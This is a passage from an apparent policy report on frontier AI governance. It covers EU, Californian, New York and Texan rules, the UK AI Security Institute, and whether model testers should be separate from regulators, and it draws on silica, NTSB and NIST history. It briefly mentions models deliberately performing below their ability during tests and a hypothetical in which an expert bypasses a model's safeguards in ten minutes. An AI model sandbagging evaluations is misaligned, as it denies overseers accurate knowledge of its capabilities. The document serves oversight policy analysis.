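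No such standard existed for these models when the duties began in August 2025. Under the Act, developers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate that they comply until one appears. The code came out in July 2025. Its safety chapter went through several rounds of drafting, with comments from developers, civil society and independent experts, according to its drafters' introduction on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The drafters called it the best framework of its kind in the world and a possible starting point for global standards.

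Developers do not have to sign the code. Meta refused in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. But the Act still applies to companies that refuse, and they must show the European Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". The code is therefore optional, though following it is generally easier than proving compliance another way.

Signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" safety framework. In the definition METR (2025) quotes, this means "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". This is demanding because a company could not defend a weak framework by pointing out that its competitors' were just as weak.

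The code's requirements resemble the institutes' work, but Article 55 does not name any institute. The code requires developers to use state-of-the-art methods to elicit models' capabilities and to guard against models that perform below their ability during tests. The UK institute had worked on both problems. This resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because specialists in this small field read one another's papers.

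Enforcement could make the connection closer. The EU belongs to the network that produced the July 2026 guidance, which covers elicitation. An official in Brussels judging whether a developer's tests were state of the art could reasonably compare them with that guidance. If the tests fell short, a text that British and American testers helped to write would count against the company, although neither country's institute could compel the company to do anything.

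The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties with fines on 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply. Four months is too short to show how strictly the AI Office will interpret the code.

The EU's experience also supports the most common objection to this route, that standards are slow. Fort notes that ISO and IEC wait for proposals from their members and typically revise a standard every five years, though a committee can reopen one sooner. At the growth rate the UK institute estimated in February 2026, cyber abilities would double nearly thirteen times in five years. In 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies to write standards for AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring. They missed the April 2025 deadline, and that November the Commission proposed postponing the rules, partly because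 the standards were not ready.

The code is the best reply to this objection. The AI Office and its independent experts drafted it in under a year by working outside the standards bodies. It gives companies less legal certainty than a proper standard would, because signing it brings no presumption of conformity. The speed seems worth that loss of certainty when the technology is changing this fast.

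### California and New York

California's SB 53 refers to standards more directly than any other American law on frontier models. It applies most heavily to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

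On its own this clause is weak, because a developer could presumably satisfy it by describing an unambitious approach to standards. The words "comply with" give it some force. If a developer writes in its framework that it tests models according to a NIST guide and then skips the tests, it has broken state law and faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. It can drop the promise, but it must publish any materially changed framework, with a justification, within 30 days. A voluntary standard thus becomes binding on a company that adopts it, for as long as it stays in the company's framework.

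*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. ARI says that in the past two years all three leading developers have retreated from their safety promises or found ways around them, and that no outside standard prevented this. SB 53 would make such a retreat more visible but would not prevent it.

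In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) defends SB 53 as a way out of an "evidence dilemma". Legislators who act too early may entrench policies that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 relies on companies to design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence, and lets government bodies check it, so that later laws can be better.

This is a good defence of SB 53 as a first law, but it depends on somebody doing the checking. Ziosi accepts that California needs to strengthen its evaluation capacity. The state government has no equivalent of the UK institute's hundred technical staff, and the US centre has stopped publishing the results that a state official might use.

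A second provision of SB 53 allows for federal guidance on incident reporting. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports of serious AI incidents, can designate a federal "guidance document" whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as California's. A developer that follows the document is "deemed in compliance" with the state's reporting rules. NIST could therefore write voluntary guidance on AI incidents that gains legal force in California without any action by Congress.

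SB 53's clause on frameworks does not name NIST, the US centre or the UK institute. Their publications could count as national standards or best practices, and a developer can choose to adopt them, but the law gives them no special status.

The phrase "industry-consensus best practices" may also let companies write their own rules. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, has been publishing papers on practice since October 2023, covering red-teaming, safety evaluations, risk thresholds and third-party assessments. These papers may be good, but if they count as the industry's consensus, the companies that SB 53 regulates will have written part of what the law refers to. The same problem applies to the formal standards bodies, whose decisions Fort describes as "industry-led and consensus-driven".

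Companies reply that they have most of the expertise. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) argues that governments should build on practices already emerging in industry while keeping authority over the requirements. Microsoft has an obvious interest in the first proposal, but the division of labour is sensible, and the company also wants government testing of the most advanced models to become compulsory.

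This route works only if the government side has people who can tell when a proposed test is too easy. An institute can supply them, because its staff have tested several companies' models and can see what one company's preferred method would miss. But committee work takes years of attending meetings. The UK institute could probably spare someone for it. The US centre has so little money that it would have to give up testing to do much of it.

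New York's RAISE Act follows the same model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. Amendments brought it closer to California's law, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they incorporate standards and best practices. As in California, the clause doesn't mention the institutes' work, but developers could incorporate that work as standards or best practices. Ziosi reports that SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois.

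New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California normally gives 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the EU code also sets different deadlines according to severity. These legislators had no widely accepted standard on AI incidents to cite, so they each had to choose their own deadlines. If an institute had published a well-argued proposal two years earlier, it might have made their work easier.

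### The Texas defence

Texas went further than California and named a NIST document in its law. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, forbids people to develop or deploy AI systems for certain purposes, such as intentionally encouraging self-harm or crime. It also gives a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review a defence if the company "substantially complies with the most recent version" of NIST's profile on generative AI, or of another recognised framework for managing AI risk.

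NIST wrote the Generative AI Profile, a supplement to its AI Risk Management Framework, under President Biden's 2023 executive order and published it in July 2024. Republican-run Texas gave the profile legal weight in June 2025, five months after President Trump revoked the order, so a technical document can evidently outlast the policy that produced it.

The Texas law cites NIST, not the centre within it. The underlying framework dates from January 2023, before the centre existed, and the defence does not depend on the centre's tests of particular models. The incentive is also fairly weak, because a company can choose another framework and the law is mostly about deliberate misuse rather than dangerous abilities that nobody intended.

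The words "most recent version" address a third objection to standards, that legislators may write early methods into law too soon. If a law passed in 2024 had required developers to run that year's cyber tests, they would now have to run tests that every leading model passes. The Texas wording lets NIST replace a poor method without waiting for the state legislature, which normally meets for a few months every two years.

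But this flexibility means that people outside Texas can change what Texas law rewards. In its 2025 Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from its risk framework. That instruction came from politicians, and a similar edit to the generative AI profile would take effect in Texas automatically.

When the standards body revises the American toy standard, the new version becomes law after 180 days unless the federal product safety regulator objects within 90 days that the change does not improve safety. Legislators could adopt the same rule for AI tests, but they would need a regulator capable of judging the revisions, and neither the United States nor Britain has one for frontier models.

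### The UK institute's October paper

The UK AI Security Institute took the second of the four steps itself on 12 October 2026 with *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which sets out the practices and controls it believes frontier developers most urgently need. The institute argues that the need is urgent because AI has advanced faster than several of the methods for managing its risks, and because risks now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development. The document draws on three years of testing and on the institute's work with the US centre and other partners.

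The emphasis on development is a change from the institute's original job of testing models shortly before release. A model can cause trouble earlier than that. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the public heard of it.

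Maheshwari and colleagues point out that SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code already require plans for managing the risks of internal use. These requirements came before there was much agreement on what a good plan would contain. The October paper may do the most good here. If other experts accept its practices, an official in Sacramento or Brussels who receives a thin plan can compare it with them.

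The institute wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers", and hoped to help establish best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards". This caution makes sense because the institute relies on developers for access to their models and wants them to help write the text. Developers would be less frank in the drafting if they expected the text to become law soon afterwards.

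Companies may have reason to expect to be held to an institute's practices even if the institute does not mandate them, because it cannot stop others from relying on them. A regulator applying a "state of the art" clause, or a judge deciding whether a company took reasonable care, may use any good evidence of what was possible at the time.

Findings are least likely to become legal standards soon in Britain, which, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out, has no statute on frontier AI that could cite them. None of the laws described here cites the October paper, which was published after all of them. For now, the paper's practices are more likely to become binding in California or the EU than in Britain, which paid for them.

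### Standards for the G20

The paper followed a promise by the prime minister. In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, Burnham committed Britain to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely and with appropriate transparency. He wanted to use Britain's G20 presidency to get agreement on them.

G20 leaders are to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026). By early December Burnham had his four guardrails but apparently no standards. He has not clearly missed a deadline, since his pledge, as the institute describes it, had no date, and Britain does not lead the G20 until 2027. But a principle such as "people can step in when AI goes wrong" still needs a great deal of work before it is precise enough for a company to follow or a court to apply.

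The diplomacy will be awkward too. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, describes a tight timetable, internal disagreements, American reservations and Chinese ambitions. In September, a White House official said Washington would press G20 members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, 2026).

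This need not rule out standards, because ISO and the institutes' network already exist. The Trump administration has shown some interest in voluntary written practice. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the administration was negotiating standards for releasing advanced models. By October the White House and several leading companies had published a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) welcomed it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, although it left other questions unanswered.

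So Britain could end up promoting one text while the United States promotes another. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* warns that if every government develops its own standards, companies could face overlapping and confusing evaluations. Within the United States, ARI (2026) has proposed that developers who meet federal standards automatically satisfy any equivalent or weaker state requirement. There is no obvious way to do the same between countries unless they agree on the text.

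Fort compared three groups of countries that might write one, and the comparison suggests what the G20 could manage.

| Group | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suitable subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, including the UK, US and EU | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The US and China, perhaps with the Seoul group | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
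| The membership of the ISO/IEC committee | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) |

These ratings are Fort's judgements from 2024, when the American government was keener on cooperation, and the first group would probably find it harder to agree on thresholds now. The G20 is closest to the second row because it includes both the United States and China. A common format for reporting AI incidents would be a realistic aim for 2027. It would not challenge any government's view of how much risk is acceptable, and the legislators in Sacramento, Albany and Brussels, who each chose their own deadlines, could cite it when they next revise their laws.

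## Whether the testing body and the regulator should be separate

An institute's advice or standard has legal effect only if someone with legal power uses it. Governments could make this process more direct by giving that power to the testers, or by creating a regulator required to act on their findings. Legislators in London and Washington considered both options in the autumn of 2026. Companies give the institutes access partly because the institutes cannot punish them, which makes the choice difficult.

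### A bad result a week before release

Suppose a developer plans to launch a closed model next Monday. Today, government testers find that the model can break into corporate networks unaided and that an expert can bypass its safeguards in ten minutes.

If the testers can only advise, as in Britain now, they call the developer the same day. The developer's engineers may well repair the safeguards or postpone the launch, or they may think the testers are exaggerating and go ahead. The institute can then warn ministers, and a minister can call the company's chief executive, but no British minister has a specific power to order a delay.

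If there is a separate regulator, the wording of its statute matters a lot. A regulator that *may request* findings has to know that a test is under way and ask for the result, which could easily take longer than a week. One that *must use* them receives the result today and then has a week to understand the test, hear the developer's objections and decide whether to order a delay. It can do this if it has technical staff and an emergency power. ControlAI, a campaign group, has proposed that Britain have a regulator that licenses advanced AI and can order a shutdown, and a separate scientific group that advises it.

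If one body both tests models and regulates developers, its testers can explain their results directly to the colleague who signs the order, perhaps within a day. However, developers may show the testers less because they know the body can act against them. A combined body also may not control releases. The EU AI Office tests models and enforces the law, but developers don't need its approval before a release, so it might not examine a model until Europeans are already using it.

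### What separation protects

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommended making the UK institute an independent technical body at arm's length from ministers. This body would develop the science of testing, promote international standards and support outside assessments of developers, but it "should not become a regulator".

The usual argument for separation is that companies that open unreleased models to British testers might show much less to people who could fine them. There is little evidence on how much less they would show. The EU AI Office is the obvious comparison, but it has been able to fine these developers only since August 2026.

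Separating the testing body from the regulator might not keep developers candid, because they care more about what the government will do with their information than about which body collects it. If the institute has to pass serious findings to a regulator that can block a launch, a developer has almost as much reason to be guarded as if the institute could block the launch itself. Legislators could reduce this problem by limiting how the regulator uses information that companies volunteer. For example, they could let it delay a dangerous release because of a flaw the company disclosed, but not fine the company for that flaw.

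The argument about scientific focus seems stronger. An enforcement agency needs results that will survive a challenge in court, so it will tend to favour simple tests with a pass mark. It will also tend to keep those tests after they stop being informative, whereas researchers can drop a test as soon as every model passes it. An agency that has approved a model also has an incentive not to discover later that the model was dangerous.

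The best evidence for combining the roles comes from September 2026, when the UK institute temporarily lost early access to new American models. Its testers were expert, friendly and unable to punish companies, but that was not enough to keep its access. If the institute had had a legal right of access, Anthropic and OpenAI could at least have cited a legal duty when the White House asked them to hold models back.

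Separating the two bodies also takes more experts. To judge the institute's tests, a regulator needs the same kind of rare specialists as the institute. Without them, it has to accept the results on trust, and its independence is mostly nominal. Britain might manage to staff two such bodies, but the US centre has too few people even for one.

### The 1983 report on risk assessment

The United States had a similar argument about cancer-causing chemicals. Critics accused federal agencies of adjusting the science to suit rules they already wanted, and some proposed moving the scientific work to a separate body. Congress asked for a study, and the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* in 1983.

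The Council distinguished risk assessment (working out what harm a substance does, and to how many people) from risk management (deciding what to do about it). It wanted agencies to clearly separate the two in their reasoning and documents, so readers could tell scientific judgements from political and economic ones.

The Council did not recommend separate agencies, though people sometimes cite the report in favour of them. It thought that moving the assessors elsewhere could delay decisions and hinder the conversations they need to have with regulators. It preferred review by independent scientists and written guidelines for interpreting incomplete data.

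A government could apply this to the model due out next Monday by producing two documents. In the first, the testers would state what the model did, how much effort they put into the tests and how uncertain they are. In the second, a different official would explain why the government was or was not delaying the launch. The testers and the official could work for the same organisation, as long as the official could not edit the testers' document.

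The comparison with chemicals is imperfect because the agencies of 1983 already had legal powers, and a scientist who wanted to test a chemical could usually buy some. British testers have no legal powers and depend on the developer for access to an unreleased model. The 1983 report is useful on how to organise a regulator, but Britain has yet to decide whether to have one.

### Britain's promised bill

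Conservative ministers presented the institute almost as an alternative to legislation. In late 2023 a UK parliamentary committee asked Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, whether to expect an AI bill that session. She said no, and added that Britain was investing more in AI safety than any other nation.

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* says that, in office, the party agreed with the Commons science committee that Britain needed legislation specific to AI, and said it would shortly publish a consultation. Labour also promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, with the stated aim of strengthening the institute's voluntary work with developers. Such a statute would have made it harder for a later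 government to abolish the institute, but would not necessarily have given it any power over companies.

In July 2025 the minister Lord Vallance said in a parliamentary answer that the government was still developing legislative proposals for the most powerful systems. That October, Baroness Lloyd answered a question in the House of Lords about whether ministers would give the institute binding regulatory functions. She emphasised the institute's commitment to "rigorous, scientific research". Parallel Parliament reproduces both answers.

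By autumn 2026, ministers had become less definite. On 23 September, Narayan (2026), the AI minister, wrote to the committee chair Liam Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He confirmed that he had not sent his cabinet colleagues a letter on AI regulation the week before, though he had published an article about it in *The Times*.

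The delay can reasonably be defended, since a frontier AI regulator set up in 2023 would have had few people who could run a test. In evidence to another committee of the UK Parliament, the AI minister described building expertise in the public sector first, notably through the institute, and then moving quickly to regulate where things go wrong. But Britain has had people who can run tests for some time now, and ministers cannot move very quickly if they have to pass a statute first.

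*Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (Holmes, 2026) describes a bill that the peer Lord Holmes first introduced in 2023. It would set up an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators, find gaps between them and monitor systemic risks. Holmes cites Ada Lovelace Institute research in which 89% of the public supported an independent regulator. The Authority would be a natural recipient of the AI safety institute's findings, but the power to coordinate regulators is much weaker than the power to stop a launch. In the Lords debate on 4 June 2026, one speaker preferred a short law giving existing regulators a duty to adopt common principles, and warned against another Online Safety Act that people would still be discussing seven years later (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

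The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September, found that many regulators deal with some harms from AI but that none coordinates regulation as a whole. According to Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026), the committee wanted a new oversight body "with teeth" covering the entire AI supply chain. The committee's main concerns were discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress. A regulator designed around those concerns would need quite different staff from one that had to judge a cyber test within a week.

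### The Commons committee's ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee worked much faster than ministers had. According to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), on 13 October it questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then representatives of four large developers, and finally the institute and senior officials. Its report, *Guardrails for growth*, was ready four weeks later and came out on 18 November.

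The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee states that "AISI is not a regulator". It adds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the government and a company disagree about a model's safety. The lack of guaranteed action is a problem if they disagree in the week before a launch.

Filling the ten gaps the committee identified would take several kinds of institution. The right-hand column of this table is an interpretation, and the committee did not assign the jobs this way.

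| Gap | Who would mainly have to fill it |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds | Ministers and Parliament |
| No statutory powers for model access | Parliament, for the testers to use |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Testers |
| Weak controls on internal use, training and containment | A regulator, with testers checking |
| No safety evidence required before release | A regulator, with testers reviewing the evidence |
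| No mandatory incident reporting | A regulator |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | A regulator or minister |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | A regulator, before anyone can download the model |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Parliament and the courts |
| Too little protection for whistleblowers | Parliament and the courts |

Testers could therefore do only a small part of this work, even with a legal right to see every model. Turning the institute into a regulator would give it many new duties and leave its technical staff less time for testing.

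The committee makes recommendations on all ten gaps, including access to models and the power to stop them. Its summary does not say whether the institute, an existing regulator or a new one should hold these powers, but it does say that the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide what risk is acceptable. The committee also wants to protect the voluntary cooperation that has made the institute's work possible. These aims fit best with giving the institute a right of access and letting a minister or a separate regulator decide whether to stop a model.

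The committee also proposes a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. This would be useful in the week before a launch, because a developer that the testers had warned about a serious danger could hardly claim later that it had not known. The testers' finding could then have legal consequences even if nobody had the power to stop the release.

A power to block AI models would let Britain keep a foreign model off its own market, but an attacker abroad could still use that model against British networks.

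Governments normally reply to a select committee within two months, so a formal response is due around mid-January 2027. By early December, the closest thing to a reply was Burnham's four guardrails, which left out the right of access and the power to stop.

### Three bills in Congress

American legislators had more specific plans. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three proposals on 4 December, when none was law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up a system for evaluating advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

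The FRONTIER Act is the oldest. Members of both parties introduced its original version in July, drawing on a broader bill, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that depended on the developer's size, including independent audits and incident reports. At the time, the sponsors wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, later revised the bill, and her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the new version.

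In September, Senator Adam Schiff praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and said legislation should require them everywhere (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). His release on the MONITOR Act, carried by Targeted News Service, is dated 3 December.

Two Democrats and one Republican sponsor the SAFE AI Act. They published an outline on 19 November and then a discussion draft. In their press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), they promised civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

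| Bill | Who tests | What government officials do | What a bad finding can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER (revised) | Independent verification organisations | The Commerce regulator sets up the evaluation system | The government can block the model, but there is no binding federal safety standard for it to fail |
| MONITOR | Independent verification organisations | The government decides whether to approve a release | Without approval, the developer cannot release the model |
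| SAFE AI | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The US centre can limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight | The model must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block its release |

A finding would take effect most automatically under MONITOR, because the developer of the dangerous model would have to wait for approval before launching it. A slow decision would therefore delay the launch, whereas in Britain a slow decision lets it go ahead. Under FRONTIER, someone in government would have to decide to intervene during the week.

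SAFE would make a last-minute discovery less likely because its evaluators would test models before the company's own staff used them, and so probably weeks before the public launch. It is also the only one of the three that would have the government test models directly. The US centre would gain extraordinary powers for such a small body. It could in effect ban fully automated AI research by capping growth in capabilities or requiring enough human oversight.

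The centre's recent history is a good reason for caution about combining testing and regulation. The White House is increasingly involved in running the centre, which no longer publishes its research. If the same officials controlled the tests, the results and the power to block, they could favour one company over another and outsiders would struggle to prove it. Published findings and a right of appeal would help. A director whom the president could not easily dismiss would also help, though the courts have made such protection harder to defend.

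Independent verification avoids some of these problems, but a verifier chosen and paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient, as critics have long said of financial auditors. The regulator could choose the verifier instead, or have government testers repeat a sample of the work. Private verification may become normal anyway. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

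SAFE's biggest weakness is its timetable. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028. By the UK institute's estimates, models equivalent to today's best closed ones would have been available to download for about a year by then.

Any of the bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control Congress after that, which should help, but the bills would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

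### A British tester and a European regulator

Britain and the EU could try a version of this separation without waiting for a British bill. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk et al., 2025) examines how the UK institute and the EU AI Office could work together. As of March 2025, the institute had evaluated 16 models but had no enforcement powers. The Office was responsible for enforcing rules but had not yet carried out a technical evaluation.

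Thurnherr and colleagues suggest four degrees of contact, depending on how sensitive the work is:

- **Collaboration:** staff work on a problem together, for example by testing a model jointly after its release.
- **Coordination:** each body adapts its work to the other's, for example by agreeing who evaluates which systems.
- **Communication:** they share information, such as reports of incidents, without expecting each other to act.
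- **Separation:** each works alone, especially if a test needs secret information or unusual access to a model.

They also suggest that the two bodies recognise each other's evaluation results. This could save developers from repeating tests and might let a British finding support a European decision. The Office would still have to understand the test well enough to defend it against the developer's lawyers.

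Confidentiality is the main obstacle to cooperation between the UK institute and the EU AI Office, because the institute holds companies' proprietary information and the Office can fine those companies. Joint testing is therefore easiest once a model is public, and a serious finding from the week before launch would be among the hardest to share. The institute could ask developers to agree in advance that it may alert the Office to a severe danger. A developer that planned to sell its model in Europe might accept, since the Office can demand information from it anyway, but it might also stop giving the institute early access to its models.

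## How earlier research bodies without rule-making power fared

Governments separated investigators from rule-makers long before AI. In the United States, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) studies dangers at work, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes. NIST, which now houses the US centre, investigated the collapse of the World Trade Center towers. None of these bodies could turn its recommendations into law. The first changes to building codes followed NIST's report on the towers by about two years, but regulators took more than 41 years to adopt the limit NIOSH had recommended on workers' exposure to silica dust.

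### Silica dust

Cutting or drilling stone, brick and concrete releases crystalline silica, a mineral dust fine enough to get deep into the lungs. It causes lung cancer and silicosis, an incurable disease. In 1970 the US Congress created two bodies to deal with workplace hazards like this. NIOSH does research, can enter workplaces to collect evidence, and recommends limits. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets the legal limits and enforces them.

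OSHA adopted its first silica limits in 1971 by copying existing rules for federal contractors. The Congressional Research Service's *Respirable Crystalline Silica in the Workplace* (2018) traces those rules to a 1929 study of granite cutters in Vermont. The study proposed a level that employers could reach with affordable ventilation, though nobody had found that this level prevented silicosis.

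In 1974 NIOSH recommended that no worker breathe more than 50 micrograms of silica per cubic metre of air, averaged over a shift. That was about half OSHA's limit for most industries and a fifth of its limit for construction. That December OSHA asked the public whether to issue a new standard based on the recommendation, but did not pursue one. It adopted a limit of 50 micrograms in March 2016.

The history in OSHA's *Occupational Exposure to Respirable Crystalline Silica* (2013), together with later records, shows roughly where the time went.

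| Period | Length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 to 1994 | 20 years | OSHA drops the 1974 idea. It restates its existing limits in 1989 and loses in court in 1992. |
| 1994 to 2003 | 9 years | OSHA names silica a priority, steps up inspections and meets employers and unions. |
| 2003 to 2011 | 7 years | A small-business panel and outside scientists review the plans. |
| 2011 to 2013 | 2½ years | The White House reviews the proposal. |
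| 2013 to 2016 | 2½ years | OSHA takes comments, holds hearings and issues the rule. |

OSHA's burden of proof is part of the explanation. It has to show that a hazard poses a significant risk and that a new limit would reduce it. In a 1980 case about benzene, the Supreme Court suggested that a one-in-a-thousand chance of death might well count as significant, while one in a billion clearly would not. OSHA also has to show that a typical firm could meet the limit in most of its operations, and that the cost would not threaten the industry's existence. Meeting these requirements took years of work on silica. But the benzene ruling came six years after NIOSH's recommendation, so it can't explain why OSHA did so little in the 1970s.

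The courts also set OSHA back more directly. In 1989 OSHA updated nearly all its exposure limits in a single rule, and in 1992 an appeals court struck the whole rule down. OSHA also lost a companion proposal that would have cut the silica limit in construction from 250 micrograms to 100.

The Milbank Memorial Fund's *The Long Struggle to Protect Workers' Lungs Against Silicosis* describes "enormous opposition" to the limit in 1974 from industries that used silica as an abrasive. Employers also fought it in 2015, when a coalition of construction trade associations put the cost of the new rule at $4.9 billion a year, compared with OSHA's estimate of just over $1 billion. Industry groups also pointed out that annual deaths from silicosis had fallen by nearly 90% between 1968 and 2010, and argued that OSHA should enforce the old limits better instead of lowering them.

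They had a point about enforcement, since 24% of the samples that inspectors took on construction sites between 1997 and 2002 were at least three times over the silica limit. But the old limits were too high to protect workers, even when employers obeyed them, and silicosis is only one of the diseases that silica causes. OSHA expected the new rule to prevent 642 deaths a year, including deaths from cancer, kidney disease and other lung diseases.

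The White House review accounts for only about 6% of the delay. It has attracted a lot of criticism because it took 921 days when the limit was 90, according to Safety+Health's *Washington Update*. But much more time passed while OSHA worked on other things, and no law required it to review its old limits regularly.

Silica was an extreme case, but OSHA is generally slow. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that 58 significant standards issued between 1981 and 2010 took an average of 93 months. The fastest took 15 months and the slowest about 19 years. The average was 55 months for the nine standards with deadlines set by Congress or a court. This suggests that deadlines speed up the process, although Congress probably set them for the hazards it cared about most, and it exempted at least three of the nine from some of the usual procedures.

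NIOSH therefore recommended the limit that eventually became law, but OSHA still had to build its own case for it. By 2016 that case included evidence that silica causes cancer, which international and American health bodies had recognised only in the 1980s and 1990s. Miners, who come under a different regulator, waited another eight years for the same limit (Federal Register, 2024).

### Transport accidents

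The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and serious accidents on roads, railways, water and pipelines. It can demand documents and take possession of wreckage. It publishes the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes to those who could make them, such as regulators, manufacturers or states. The Board began in 1967 as part of the new Department of Transportation. In 1974 Congress made it fully independent and allowed it to assess how well government agencies were keeping transport safe.

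According to the NTSB's *FY2025 Performance and Accountability Report*, the Board has issued over 15,682 recommendations, and 82% have closed in an "acceptable" status. Another 1,143 were still open at the end of September 2025. This is an impressive record for a body that cannot order anyone to act, but the 82% doesn't measure how many recommendations became rules. The Board itself decides the status, according to its *Status Explanation*. It closes a recommendation as acceptable when the recipient reports having done what the Board wanted, which may not involve any law.

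For example, after a ship's anchor struck an underwater oil pipeline off California in 2021, the Board asked the federal pipeline regulator to publish a bulletin encouraging operators to manage safety more systematically. The regulator did so in March 2025. The Board counts the recommendation as adopted, but operators can ignore the bulletin. In another case, a manufacturer rewrote its maintenance manual after a seaplane crash killed ten people.

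Regulators seem harder to persuade than other recipients. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* (2025) lists 113 recommendations closed as acceptable that year and 12 closed as unacceptable. For the Federal Aviation Administration, nine closed as acceptable and six as unacceptable. Another 197 recommendations to transport regulators and the Coast Guard were still open at year's end after responses the Board considered unacceptable. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page gives lower totals for 2025, 67 acceptable and nine unacceptable, but the acceptance rate is about 90% on either count.

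The Board's recommendations are hard to ignore because the law requires the transportation secretary to answer each one in writing within 90 days, with reasons for any refusal. The department's agencies deal with them individually. *NTSB Safety Recommendations*, a page by the pipeline regulator PHMSA, says the agency is "required by law to respond". If the secretary refuses, the Board can keep a recommendation open for years, mention it after every similar accident, and eventually record that the recipient failed to act, as NTSB (2019) did with a highway recommendation from 2012.

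Automatic train control took far longer. After a 1969 collision in Connecticut, the Board began calling for systems that stop a train when its driver fails to. Congress required them on many lines only after a head-on collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people in September 2008. It passed the law the following month, and railways finished installing the systems in December 2020.

Even after a disaster, the recommendations of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) may not become law. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The Board issued urgent recommendations that March, which the transportation secretary acted on immediately. The Board made 50 more at the end of its investigation in January 2026. Six months later its chair, Jennifer Homendy, complained that the country was "no closer today" to fixing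 many of the problems, as quoted in WTOP's *NTSB chair pleads for urgency from Congress* (2026).

One of those recommendations was to require equipment that receives the positions of nearby aircraft. AVweb's *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* reports that, in simulations, this equipment could have alerted the pilots 59 seconds before the collision. The House and Senate had written competing bills and had to agree on one text, which they had not done by late July. The urgent recommendations did not need Congress, because the secretary could act on them with powers he already had.

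### The World Trade Center

NIST has no authority over buildings. In the United States, states and cities make building law, usually by adopting a model code from the International Code Council, a private body. NIST therefore has to persuade the Council's members, and then a state or city, before any builder must follow its recommendations.

Investigators who studied the site soon after the attacks struggled to get access and documents, so in October 2002 Congress passed a law that let NIST's teams enter the sites of building disasters and demand records. The law did not give NIST the power to regulate anyone.

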